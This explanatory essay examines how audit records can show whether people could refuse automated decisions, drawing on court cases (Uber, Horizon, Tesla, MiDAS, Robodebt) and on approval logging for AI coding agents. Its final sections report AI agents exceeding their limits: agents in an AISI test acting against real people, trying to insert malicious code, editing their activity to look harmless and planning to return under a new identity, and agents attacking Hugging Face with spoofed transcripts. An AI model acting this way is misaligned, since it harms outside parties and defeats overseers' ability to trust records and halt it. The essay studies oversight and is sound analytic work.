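If the penalty for a false entry equals the loss from a missing record, an agency gains by fabricating records unless investigators catch more than half of the false entries. If the penalty is four times the loss, they need to catch only a fifth. Treating missing records more harshly without raising the penalty for false entries therefore makes fabrication more attractive. An agency that would never forge a log might still add a compulsory box that reads "I had enough time to consider this case", which every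 reviewer would tick. *Bounded Loops* calls this problem *self-attestation*, because the party under examination supplies the value that the check relies on.

The best way to counter fabrication is to give more weight to records that the agency does not write, such as the mailing firm's, which are also the records it is least able to lose. The rule could also push agencies to keep personal data for far too long, so it should not apply to records they deleted under a lawful schedule before anyone complained.

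Several intermediate rules keep most of the benefit:

- *Let the agency fill the gap.* The missing record creates a presumption that the reviewer could not refuse, and the agency can rebut it with other evidence, such as a rota and successful tests of the reject button before and after that day.
- *Require a duty.* The presumption applies only if the agency should have kept the record. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a claim over hearing loss, the employer had failed in its duty to measure the noise. The English Court of Appeal said that judges in such cases should view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the employer's critically. The claimant still needs some evidence.
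- *Match the consequence to the fault.* As under Rule 37(e), careless loss leads to measures that repair the harm, and only deliberate destruction leads to punishment.
- *Tolerate a few gaps.* An agency passes if failures and missing records together stay below a limit set in advance, such as 2%. This allows for ordinary accidents, although it does nothing for the person whose record is missing.

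For case 4471, I would combine the first three. If the agency should have kept the permissions history and has no other evidence that the reviewer could reject the recommendation, it should restore the benefit and have somebody with clear authority decide the case again. The investigator should still report that nobody knows whether the first reviewer could have refused.

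## How have audit trails failed in real automated decision systems?

Courts and inquiries have had to ask the question in case 4471 about real people, usually years after the decision. In most of these disputes, a record that would have helped existed, but the person who needed it didn't have it. Some cases are directly about whether anyone could refuse an automated decision. Others, including the Post Office's Horizon scandal, are mainly about whether the records were reliable.

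### Uber's two reviewers

In 2020 four drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam for closing their accounts over alleged fraud. They said software had dismissed them. Uber replied that its specialist team had reviewed each case by hand (The Next Web, 2020).

*Uber judgment*, a law firm commentary by BDK Advokati, summarises Uber's description of its process. Software flagged a driver for suspected fraud, and two members of Uber's risk team then examined the case, with written instructions to look at facts beyond the software's findings. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling, adds that the two had to agree before Uber closed an account. Under the stated process, either of them could therefore have stopped a deactivation by disagreeing. The first court accepted that people had been involved.

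On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided otherwise for three of the four drivers. The court found the reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers, whose barrister advised the drivers' lawyer.

Uber could describe its procedure but had little evidence of how it had handled these three drivers' cases. It didn't explain how its staff had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anybody had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court also had no examples or figures for drivers whose accounts had depended on a conversation with Uber's risk team in Kraków after a temporary block.

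The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, which nobody disputed, and the court thought the interview made human intervention plausible enough. An interview is weak evidence that a person could have refused the decision, because it shows that someone at Uber spoke to the driver but not that the interviewer could have kept the account open.

The judgment mostly settles who loses when the evidence leaves doubt. The reviewers may have read the other three files carefully, but only Uber could have shown that, and it didn't. Its best evidence would have been a list of drivers whom the software flagged and the reviewers cleared, with the reviewers' reasons.

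Whether a human was involved also determined what the drivers could find out. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but the court held that this right covers only fully automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) criticises this reading in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* and notes that Austria's regulator granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. Under the Dutch reading, a company no longer has to explain its software under this right if it persuades a court that a person took part in the decision. The driver then loses information that might have shown how little that person contributed. The interviewed driver's request for information also failed.

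The other three won theirs, although Uber objected that the details were trade secrets. Uber did not comply, and in October 2023 the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for its conduct between 2018 and 2022. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the regulator found software had suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud and permanently removed those with persistently low ratings, with no human assessment in either case. Uber is appealing. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation, according to a Reuters report reproduced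 by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

Supporting that "never" would require a record of a reviewer's decision for every permanent removal over those years. But the fine came six years after the drivers' complaint reached the French regulator in 2020, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). An organisation that kept its logs for six months, the minimum in the AI Act, would no longer have had the records to check.

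### Horizon and the entries nobody could see

The UK Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, who run branches under contract, generally had to cover any shortfall that Horizon showed. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

For years the Post Office maintained that nobody could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. This mattered in every disputed case because, if true, it meant an unexplained entry must have come from inside the branch. In *Bates v Post Office*, a case brought by about 550 subpostmasters, the High Court found in December 2019 that the claim was false. Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions from outside. In the first version of Horizon, they could do so through the branch's own counter, and the records would then attribute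 the entry to whoever had logged in there. Fujitsu changed its evidence about remote access after Richard Roll, a former engineer, described how the support team had worked.

An investigator can find such an entry by matching the branch's transactions against a log of what the support staff did. Neither a hash chain nor a closer look at the branch's records would have revealed it. The claimants also obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted handing over. It recorded bugs that could produce shortfalls without anyone altering the accounts.

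Horizon calculated balances and did not recommend prosecutions, so the case is mostly about whether people could rely on a record. But subpostmasters also had trouble refusing the system's figures. In an earlier judgment in the same litigation, the court found that the system had no option for disputing a shortfall. Subpostmasters had to accept the figure on the screen to carry on trading into the next accounting period, and anyone who disagreed had to ring a helpline. A recorded acceptance is poor evidence of agreement when the screen offers no other option.

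### Audit data that stayed with the supplier

Fujitsu also held fuller audit data on each branch's Horizon transactions. The Post Office could request it, but its contract covered only a limited number of requests a year, and additional requests cost extra.

In April 2021, in *Hamilton v Post Office*, the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 of the 42 people who had appealed. In many of these cases, the court found no sign that the Post Office had obtained the audit data for the prosecution, and no proof of an actual loss rather than a shortage generated by Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. The Post Office could have used the audit data to check its evidence but often didn't, and the defendants depended on the Post Office to request the data.

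This division of records is probably common. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 39% of respondents said other businesses helped operate their algorithmic systems. When asked who had designed the systems, 41% named contractors or consultants, 32% named organisations hired to build a custom system, and 30% named general commercial products. Respondents could choose more than one answer. The survey didn't measure how many organisations could get a supplier's logs when they needed them.

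The terms of access to logs can matter as much as access itself. If a benefits agency has to pay its vendor for each log, it will tend to check only the cases it already doubts and miss wrong decisions that look ordinary. A fixed-price contract covering every log would remove that incentive. The contract could also require the vendor to respond to requests from the affected person.

### The crash file that Tesla could not find

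On 25 April 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe in Florida. The impact threw the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon and killed her. Her family and Dillon Angulo, who was badly injured, sued Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

According to Electrek (2025), which draws on the trial transcript, the car packed its video and sensor data into a single file within about three minutes of the crash. It sent this *collision snapshot* to Tesla's server and then deleted its own copy, so only Tesla had access. The police repeatedly asked for the data but did not get it. In the lawsuit, Tesla claimed it could not find the data.

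The plaintiffs recovered the crash records from the car. TechSpot's *Hacker's intervention exposes Tesla crash records, shifts legal precedent* describes how they got the original hardware from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had extracted data from damaged Teslas before. He warned them against simply switching the units on. Deleting a file usually only marks its space as available, so the contents survive until the computer overwrites them, which it may do as soon as it starts.

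According to a Washington Post report quoted by FlowingData (2025), a man working from a forensic copy took only minutes to find key crash data marked for deletion. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

That confirmation of receipt is the most useful part because it contradicts any claim that Tesla never had the data. A line recording only that the car had sent a file would not show whether the file arrived, as with the lost cancellation in case 4472. Electrek calls the company's conduct deception, but the files on the car don't show whether Tesla failed to produce the data because of a deliberate lie, a careless search, or a later loss on its server.

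The hardware helped the plaintiffs because Tesla no longer controlled it, although the data on it was not a strictly independent record, since Tesla's own software wrote it. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the vehicle safety expert Koopman said nobody should touch the computer after a serious Tesla crash. He added that a small memory card behind the dashboard can hold data going back to the day the owner bought the car, and guessed that the plaintiffs' expert had used it.

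The data was relevant to whether the driver could have refused the automated decision, as well as to the dispute over the reliability of records. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla's defence included the warnings in its manuals that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had detected the Tahoe and failed to warn the driver. The driver could have braked without a warning, so the snapshot could not prove that refusal was impossible. But it could show what the car had detected and when, which helps to determine how much time to react a warning would have given a distracted driver.

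In August 2025 the jury assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and the rest to the driver, and held Tesla liable for about $243 million, most of it punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

The public might easily never have learned about the missing file. The plaintiffs told the Washington Post that Tesla had offered them a confidential settlement, in an article that The Spokesman-Review appears to have reprinted. They turned it down partly because they wanted people to know about the battle over the data. Tesla declined to comment. Such offers are common, so nobody can use the number of cases that reach a verdict to estimate how often companies fail to produce crash data.

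### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. MiDAS made many of its fraud findings without any staff involvement. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives a total of 53,633 flagged cases.

The agency still had the case files, and it later reviewed them itself, working with the US Department of Labor on the first batch. The table combines the results for the fully automated cases, from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), with interim results that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) published in May 2017 for the cases with some staff involvement:

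| | Fully automated | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 22,427 | 14,454 of about 28,000 |
| Fraud findings reversed | 20,965 | 6,872 |
| Share reversed | 93% | 47.5% |

The figures don't establish whether staff halved the error rate. If 93 of every 100 flags were wrong in both groups, staff would have had to dismiss about 87 of the 93 wrong flags and none of the seven right ones for only 47.5% of the remaining findings to be wrong. Alternatively, staff may have approved every flag they saw, and those flags may have been more accurate to begin with. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to know how many flags staff dismissed. It would also help to know what staff did, since the agency's phrase "some level of staff involvement" could mean anything from a full investigation to a click.

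Whichever account is correct, thousands of findings that staff had handled were wrong. In 72% of the reversals with staff involvement, the agency cited its earlier averaging of quarterly wages. Someone might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lose the job and claim benefits for the remaining eight. Averaged over the quarter, those earnings come to $500 a week, which makes eight honest weekly claims look false. A caseworker could have noticed this by asking the employer for weekly figures.

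Rechecking a small sample would have exposed the problem early. If the error rate was already 93% in the first month, someone who rechecked 30 of the fully automated findings then would have found about 28 of them wrong.

Another frequently repeated figure, 92%, covers only cases that were appealed. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) attributes it to the state auditor and explains that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals. People who appeal are not a random sample, so the figure's closeness to 93% is partly coincidence.

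Many people had no real chance to appeal. The same article reports the auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency failed to give accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. MiDAS also judged claims from as far back as 2007, according to Government Technology, so an address on file could have been years out of date. A log of notices sent would have looked complete, but proof of delivery, or even a count of returned letters, would have shown that the people affected had no working way to refuse the decision.

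If the 47.5% rate held for all 28,000 cases with staff involvement, the agency wrongly accused about 34,000 people in total. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the total at about 40,000 and reports a $20 million settlement nearly nine years after the events. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015.

### Robodebt and the burden of old payslips

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake with annual figures. The government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with averages from tax data, and sent debt notices where the two differed. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would average A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. If they claimed benefits in the second half and truthfully reported no earnings, they would appear to have 13 fortnights of undeclared income.

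The government treated these differences as debts. It wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, according to The New Daily (2023). The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a Royal Commission later called it "neither fair nor legal" (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

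In principle, recipients could correct the figures. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* summarises what the commission found about how this worked:

- For certain periods, the letters had no contact number.
- The letters did not explain why or how a debt had arisen.
- Recipients had to submit payslips and bank statements online, and often could not resolve the problem by phone or at an office.
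- The commission received evidence that Centrelink, the benefits agency, refused to review debts without those documents.

The last of these reversed the usual rule that missing records count against whoever claims the debt. The government had no fortnightly pay figures to support its claim, but recipients who had none either still lost.

The volume of notices also left staff little time to consider each one. By late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 a week, according to the Law Society Journal. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken over 3,300 hours a week, or about 90 full-time staff. The department hired short-term employees to handle the inquiries, but they lacked the necessary expertise.

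Some frontline Centrelink staff apparently could not override automated debt calls. A witness quoted on the law blog barnoldlaw (2022) had asked Centrelink about a debt call to somebody else, and staff first thought it was probably a scam. After two more calls, staff said that the computer was making them and that "they can't be overridden". They could only offer to reduce the amount to repay. This is one person's recollection, and the software may well have had a way to stop the calls. If it did, these employees either didn't know about it or weren't allowed to use it, and the calls continued.

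Most of the public evidence came out through a commission with legal powers. The government gave it over 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses testified, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). A single recipient could not have obtained this much evidence. Simpler checks could have exposed parts of the problem much earlier. An official could have read a sample of the letters to see whether they included a phone number, or counted the review requests that Centrelink turned away for lack of documents, which a log of only completed reviews would have left out.

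### Records changed before the audit

In all these cases, the investigators arrived after the event. Staff who know an audit is coming can prepare the records for it. One respondent described temporary mass edits of this kind to Chappidi and colleagues.

This was a single answer. The survey's participants came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience. The paper lists several ways staff could undermine record-keeping, such as changing the time of an entry, choosing a flattering category, or omitting or inventing information. The list describes possibilities and does not count what respondents reported.

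The survey gives better evidence about motive. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance. A reviewer whose pay or job depends on a log has a reason to make it look good, whether or not the reviews were careful. But of the 58 respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 described the change as positive, and some said colleagues had become more careful.

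Staff can also shape a record without falsifying any entry. Chappidi and colleagues give the example of "coffee badging", in which employees who must come to the office tap their card at the door and leave soon afterwards. Amazon responded by counting a visit only if it lasted at least two hours, which requires a record of when people leave.

Temporary edits are easier to catch. If the system keeps every version of an entry, the edits appear in two bursts, one before the audit and one after it. If it keeps only the latest version, an auditor can use a copy made before the audit was announced, or compare copies from dates that the staff did not know in advance. But outsiders may rarely ask, since only 11% of respondents said that another organisation had ever queried or challenged their records.

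### The record that would have exposed each failure

In the table, "refusal" marks cases that bear directly on whether a person could reject or contest a decision, and "reliability" marks cases mainly about whether anyone could trust or obtain the records.

| Failure | Case | Record that would have exposed it | Refusal or reliability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company asserts human review without evidence | Uber | A record of each review, and a list of flagged drivers whom reviewers cleared | Refusal |
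| A supplier's staff make entries in a branch's name | Horizon | A log of the support staff's actions, matched against the branch's transactions | Reliability |
| A prosecutor does not obtain the supplier's data | Horizon prosecutions | The audit data for the branch, and proof of an actual loss | Reliability |
| A company cannot find data that it received | *Benavides v. Tesla* | The car's own copy and the confirmation of receipt, in police custody | Reliability, although the data also bore on the driver's chance to intervene |
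| Software accuses people who get no proper notice | MiDAS | Proof of delivery, a recheck of sampled findings, and a count of flags that staff dismissed | Refusal |
| People cannot get a debt reviewed | Robodebt | Copies of the letters, and a log of every request, including those that staff turned away | Refusal |
| Staff edit records for an audit and change them back | One survey response | A full edit history, or copies from dates unknown to staff | Reliability |

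## What records are needed when an AI agent asks for approval?

Most of the automated decisions described so far were about people. An AI agent also takes actions for its user, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and may ask for permission first. If the action does harm, the company that supplied or deployed the agent can reply that the user could have refused.

### What can happen to a prompt

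Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex follow the same basic steps. The AI model proposes an action, such as running a command. The software around the model checks the action against the user's settings, then runs it, blocks it or shows the user a prompt. In Codex, a *sandbox* limits which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the network. When the agent needs to go outside the sandbox, the user can approve only that action or all actions of the same type for the rest of the session (OpenAI, 2026).

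Software sometimes answers an agent's request for approval instead of a person. Codex users can have the software reject categories of prompts automatically, according to OpenAI's documentation, or have it send requests to a second AI agent, a feature described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Claude Code can also run without a screen for asking anyone. If its automatic checks block such a session three times in a row or twenty times in total, the software shuts it down, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

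A log entry that reads "approved" or "rejected" is therefore ambiguous unless it also identifies who or what decided. The table adapts the earlier list of fields for refusals to the ways a prompt can end:

| Outcome | What to log | Mistake this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves | The account, the text on the screen, the exact action, and the times of the prompt and the answer | Treating approval of one action as approval of another |
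| A person refuses | The same, plus any reason and evidence that the action did not run | Counting a click as a refusal that worked |
| The prompt times out | When it appeared and expired, whether anybody had it on screen, and what the agent did next | Treating silence as a decision |
| An earlier approval covers the action | The permission, who gave it and when, its limits and expiry, and each action that relied on it | Presenting an old, general permission as a new decision |
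| Software decides | The rule or reviewing model, its version and its reason | Counting the decision as a person's |
| A person interrupts the agent | The time, and which actions had already finished | Assuming that the interruption undid them |

A timeout is easy to misread as a person's decision. Suppose a prompt appears at 16:00 and expires at 16:02 while the user is at lunch. If the agent then goes ahead, the timeout has the effect of an approval, and if it stops, the effect of a refusal, but nobody decided anything in either case. The two minutes weren't an intervention window either, because nobody saw the prompt. If the user clicks "refuse" at 16:03, the log should show that the answer came too late.

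Agents also often continue a task after a refusal. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's reviewing agent rejects an action, Codex finds an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases. An agent may do the same after a person refuses. The log should link the next attempt to the refused one so that a reader can tell a safer alternative from the same action in another form.

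Some products already record much of this. Codex can export its approval decisions, the results of its actions, and each network connection it allowed or blocked. With all three, an investigator could often trace what happened after a refusal, although every entry would come from software that the agent's operator runs.

### "A person approves every external email"

Zhao and colleagues show how to check a claim about approvals when several parties keep records. They invented the records for teaching and did not run an agent. In their example, a firm's agent summarises the documents in a folder and emails them, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email".

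The first step is to restate the firm's sentence as a claim an auditor can test. The new claim is that every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment in March 2026 met version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a *grant* before the email goes out, and the grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. This claim is narrower than the firm's sentence because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents at once.

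Three parties write the records:

- The agent logs its own actions.
- An authorization server, which another team runs, logs each grant and who approved it.
- A mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs each delivery and computes the attachment's fingerprint for itself.

The example then goes through five states of the evidence:

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
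| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets the agent email any address | March claim undecidable |
| B | All three logs agree on one email's recipient and attachment, and the server shows that a person approved the grant | This email met P-7 |
| C | The agent's chat window logged a confirmation and the gateway logged a delivery, but the server's complete log has no grant | This email violated P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
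| D | The agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, and the gateway lists four from the same account | Undecidable for the fourth email, because a person may have used the account |

State A shows that nothing in the configuration limits whom the agent can email, but not what it sent in March.

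Even in State B, the timestamps prove that the approval came before the delivery only if the server's and gateway's clocks agree to within four seconds. The server logged the approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gateway check for a grant before it delivers anything, which would establish the order without comparing clocks.

State B also covers only one email. To support the March claim, an auditor would have to match every delivery in a complete gateway log to a valid grant.

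### Why a click is not a grant

In State C, a user called Alvarez apparently clicked to confirm an email to a press address. The agent's own interface wrote the log entry, so the entry shows only that the interface recorded a confirmation under Alvarez's account. A grant is better evidence than this entry.

First, it matters who writes the approval record. If only the agent's software records approvals, it could log a confirmation that nobody gave, so the claim is at best undecidable, as it is with a log that might omit events. Zhao and colleagues compare recording approvals separately to an ordinary accounting control, in which one person approves a payment, another makes it, and the approval has its own record.

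The other reason is that the grant names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, both of which the gateway records independently. If the attachment changes after the approval, its fingerprint no longer matches and the grant doesn't cover the email. The confirmation in State C contains only an account name and a time, so it doesn't show which version of the document Alvarez saw.

A draft internet standard for identifying AI agents similarly states that local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and ties them to a grant from the server. But its minimum fields for audit logs include the requested action without details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields could show that somebody authorized an email but not who would receive it. The draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty.

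Grants have limits too. A colleague could be using Alvarez's login, and neither a click nor a grant shows what the person understood.

The email in State C broke P-7, but Alvarez may still have read it carefully and wanted to send it. If so, the firm's original sentence would be true of this email. Whether a person really approved it cannot be determined, and an auditor should report that separately from the breach.

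None of the five states includes a refusal. If Alvarez had refused an email, the authorization server would have no record of a grant and the gateway would have no record of a delivery. The logs would look the same if the prompt had expired or the agent had never asked. To prove a refusal, the server would also have to log requests that people rejected or left unanswered. The gateway's log could then show whether the email was sent anyway.

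### Two designs for recording decisions

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies a system that checks each of an agent's actions before it runs. The system can allow, deny, modify or defer the action, or ask a person to authorize it, which Errico calls *step-up*. Each decision produces a receipt that links the action to its context, the decision and the outcome. The receipt must include the rule that applied and the reason for the decision, for denials and deferrals as well as approvals.

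For example, one rule in the paper denies an email to an outside address if the agent read personal data earlier in the session. The recorded reason is "External email after PII (personally identifiable information) access".

The system defers an action when it can't yet determine whether the action is safe. Errico's example is an agent that starts replacing passwords or keys outside the usual maintenance hours. The system suspends the action and has to keep track of both the action and who requested it until someone or something resolves the doubt. This would help with timeouts, because an unanswered request would remain on record as unanswered.

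A receipt for a denied action doesn't necessarily show that a person refused it, because a rule decides most of these cases. Only step-up always involves a person. An organisation that counted every denial as human oversight could report thousands of refusals in a month when nobody looked at an approval prompt.

AARM is a specification of what such a system must do, and Errico states that building one is not the aim. Zhou's CATP is a working program with a narrower purpose. Claude Code or Codex calls it before an action, and CATP checks the action against a written policy. It saves the decision to disk before it returns permission, and if it can't save the record, it blocks the action.

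If an organisation applied this rule to human approvals, the agent could not send an email until the approval was safely stored. A missing approval record would then suggest that something had bypassed the check or somebody had removed the record later. However, a full disk could stop the agent from working.

Zhou tested CATP in 29 scenarios, including two in which the program had no permission to write its records, and CATP behaved as he expected in all of them. He also ran eight cases with the real Claude Code and Codex programs, using a script instead of an AI model to choose the actions. The four allowed actions ran, and the four denied ones left no file. Other tests simulated failures during saving, but none involved a real power cut or system crash.

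CATP lets actions through if there is no policy file. The same rule can work differently in Claude Code and Codex because they describe their actions differently, so proof that a rule was in force doesn't prove that it could have stopped a particular action. A CATP receipt for an allowed action doesn't prove that the action ran. The tested decisions came from a written policy, so the results provide little evidence about whether a person could have refused.

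### How often users approve

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts. Anthropic's other article on auto mode gives 93%. These figures don't show how carefully users read the prompts, because most of the proposed actions are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve them too.

Many users also choose to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Anthropic says 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules nearly as broad, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. It also says 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

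OpenAI has less detailed figures. Trębacz and colleagues give what they call an illustrative snapshot of its internal use, in which 720 of 10,000 actions went outside the sandbox and would have interrupted a user who approved actions manually. Answering those prompts at ten seconds each would take two hours. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the 720 actions and rejected seven, and in three of those seven cases the agent stopped to ask the user.

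A user can also refuse by letting the agent work and interrupting it when something looks wrong. Anthropic measured these interruptions in February 2026. The Decoder reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain News, this rose to more than 40% by about 750 sessions, while the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to 9%.

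A higher interruption rate among experienced users doesn't necessarily mean that they supervise more closely, because someone who approves each action can refuse at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's study, notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the change may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences. Comparing interruption rates therefore requires a record of each session's settings.

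Anthropic also ran an experiment similar to a large test with seeded cases. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

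The testers knew they were in a study, though not what it measured, and they weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the comparison because it was about to make the automatic check its default. Still, the drop during a session is a good reason to log how many prompts a user had already answered, since the fiftieth approval of an afternoon is weaker evidence of consideration than the first.

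The experiment also shows why a log needs both the text on the screen and the action that ran. Anthropic changed only the text, so nothing dangerous ran when people approved it. A log of only the commands that ran would show 1,053 ordinary sessions, with no sign that 910 people had approved a dangerous command.

### One action at a time, or a batch?

Asking a person to approve every action produces a separate record for each one, but Zhao and colleagues warn that it may encourage automation bias. They recommend letting the person approve a limited batch of actions through the authorization server, because an auditor can still check each action against that approval.

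Suppose Alvarez has to send 40 documents to an outside lawyer. Instead of answering 40 prompts during the afternoon, Alvarez can approve the documents as a batch, from one list that shows each one and the lawyer's address. The approval is valid until 18:00. The grant contains 40 fingerprints, so the gateway's log would show a 41st document or a different recipient as clearly as it would with separate grants.

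A rule that approves every command starting with "python" is much harder to check. Python is a general programming language, so such a command can do almost anything, and the rule doesn't show what the user agreed to. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had this rule. Claude Code's auto mode doesn't apply such broad rules.

Clear limits also help when software has to work out what a user agreed to. Anthropic tested its automatic check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission for the action. A grant that lists the documents it covers and the time it expires leaves less to interpret.

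It is less clear whether people review batches better. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual prompts, which suggests that they give plans more thought. But a user may reject a plan to get a different design, and Anthropic doesn't report how many dangerous steps people notice in plans. An organisation could test this by planting a wrong document in some of its batches.

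With batch approval, one careless click releases all 40 documents, so Alvarez needs a way to refuse some and approve the rest. The documents must also be final before Alvarez approves them.

Each document also has its own deadline for refusal. If the agent sends the 40 emails one a minute, starting a minute after the approval, and Alvarez withdraws the grant after twelve and a half minutes, 12 emails have already gone. The withdrawal stops the other 28 only if the gateway checks the grant before each delivery. The server should log the time of the withdrawal, because without it a later reader would see a valid approval for all 40.

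### A refusal by somebody outside the test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing AI agents' hacking skills with open internet access and some safety filters off. During the test, a person who had no part in it refused an agent's proposal. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the technical report, which counts 19 such actions in 122 attempts between 25 and 28 July.

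In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. According to Scientific American, the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

The maintainer could refuse because the project had its own review process, which neither the agent nor AISI controlled, and not because the agent had asked for approval. The project's record of the rejection is therefore much better evidence than an entry in the agent's log that a person had refused. AISI's alarm also came from general monitoring, which detected unusual network traffic, rather than from the agent's log.

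But an outside website can be an unreliable record. When challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, so the project's pages are good evidence of what the maintainer saw only if the site keeps earlier versions or somebody saved a copy. Scientific American also reports that the agent considered returning under a new identity. A record that identified the rejected code by its fingerprint would help the project recognise an exact copy from another account.

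The rejection shows that this maintainer could refuse, but not that other maintainers would. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) reports AISI's view that in several cases only human vigilance, and no dependable technical barrier, separated failure from success. Neely concludes that people who approve an agent's actions need information that doesn't come from the agent. An approval record should therefore show where each piece of information on the approver's screen came from.

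### Records from the Hugging Face incident

In the same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. METR (2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

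The investigators had transcripts of the agents' work, but 7% of those examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI also decided which dates counted as part of the incident, 7 to 13 July.

To determine whether a person could have stopped the agents, an investigator would need to know which warnings reached OpenAI's staff and when, who was on duty with authority to halt the agents, and whether the means of halting them worked that week. Transcripts of what the agents did, even if genuine, cannot establish whether a person could have stopped them.
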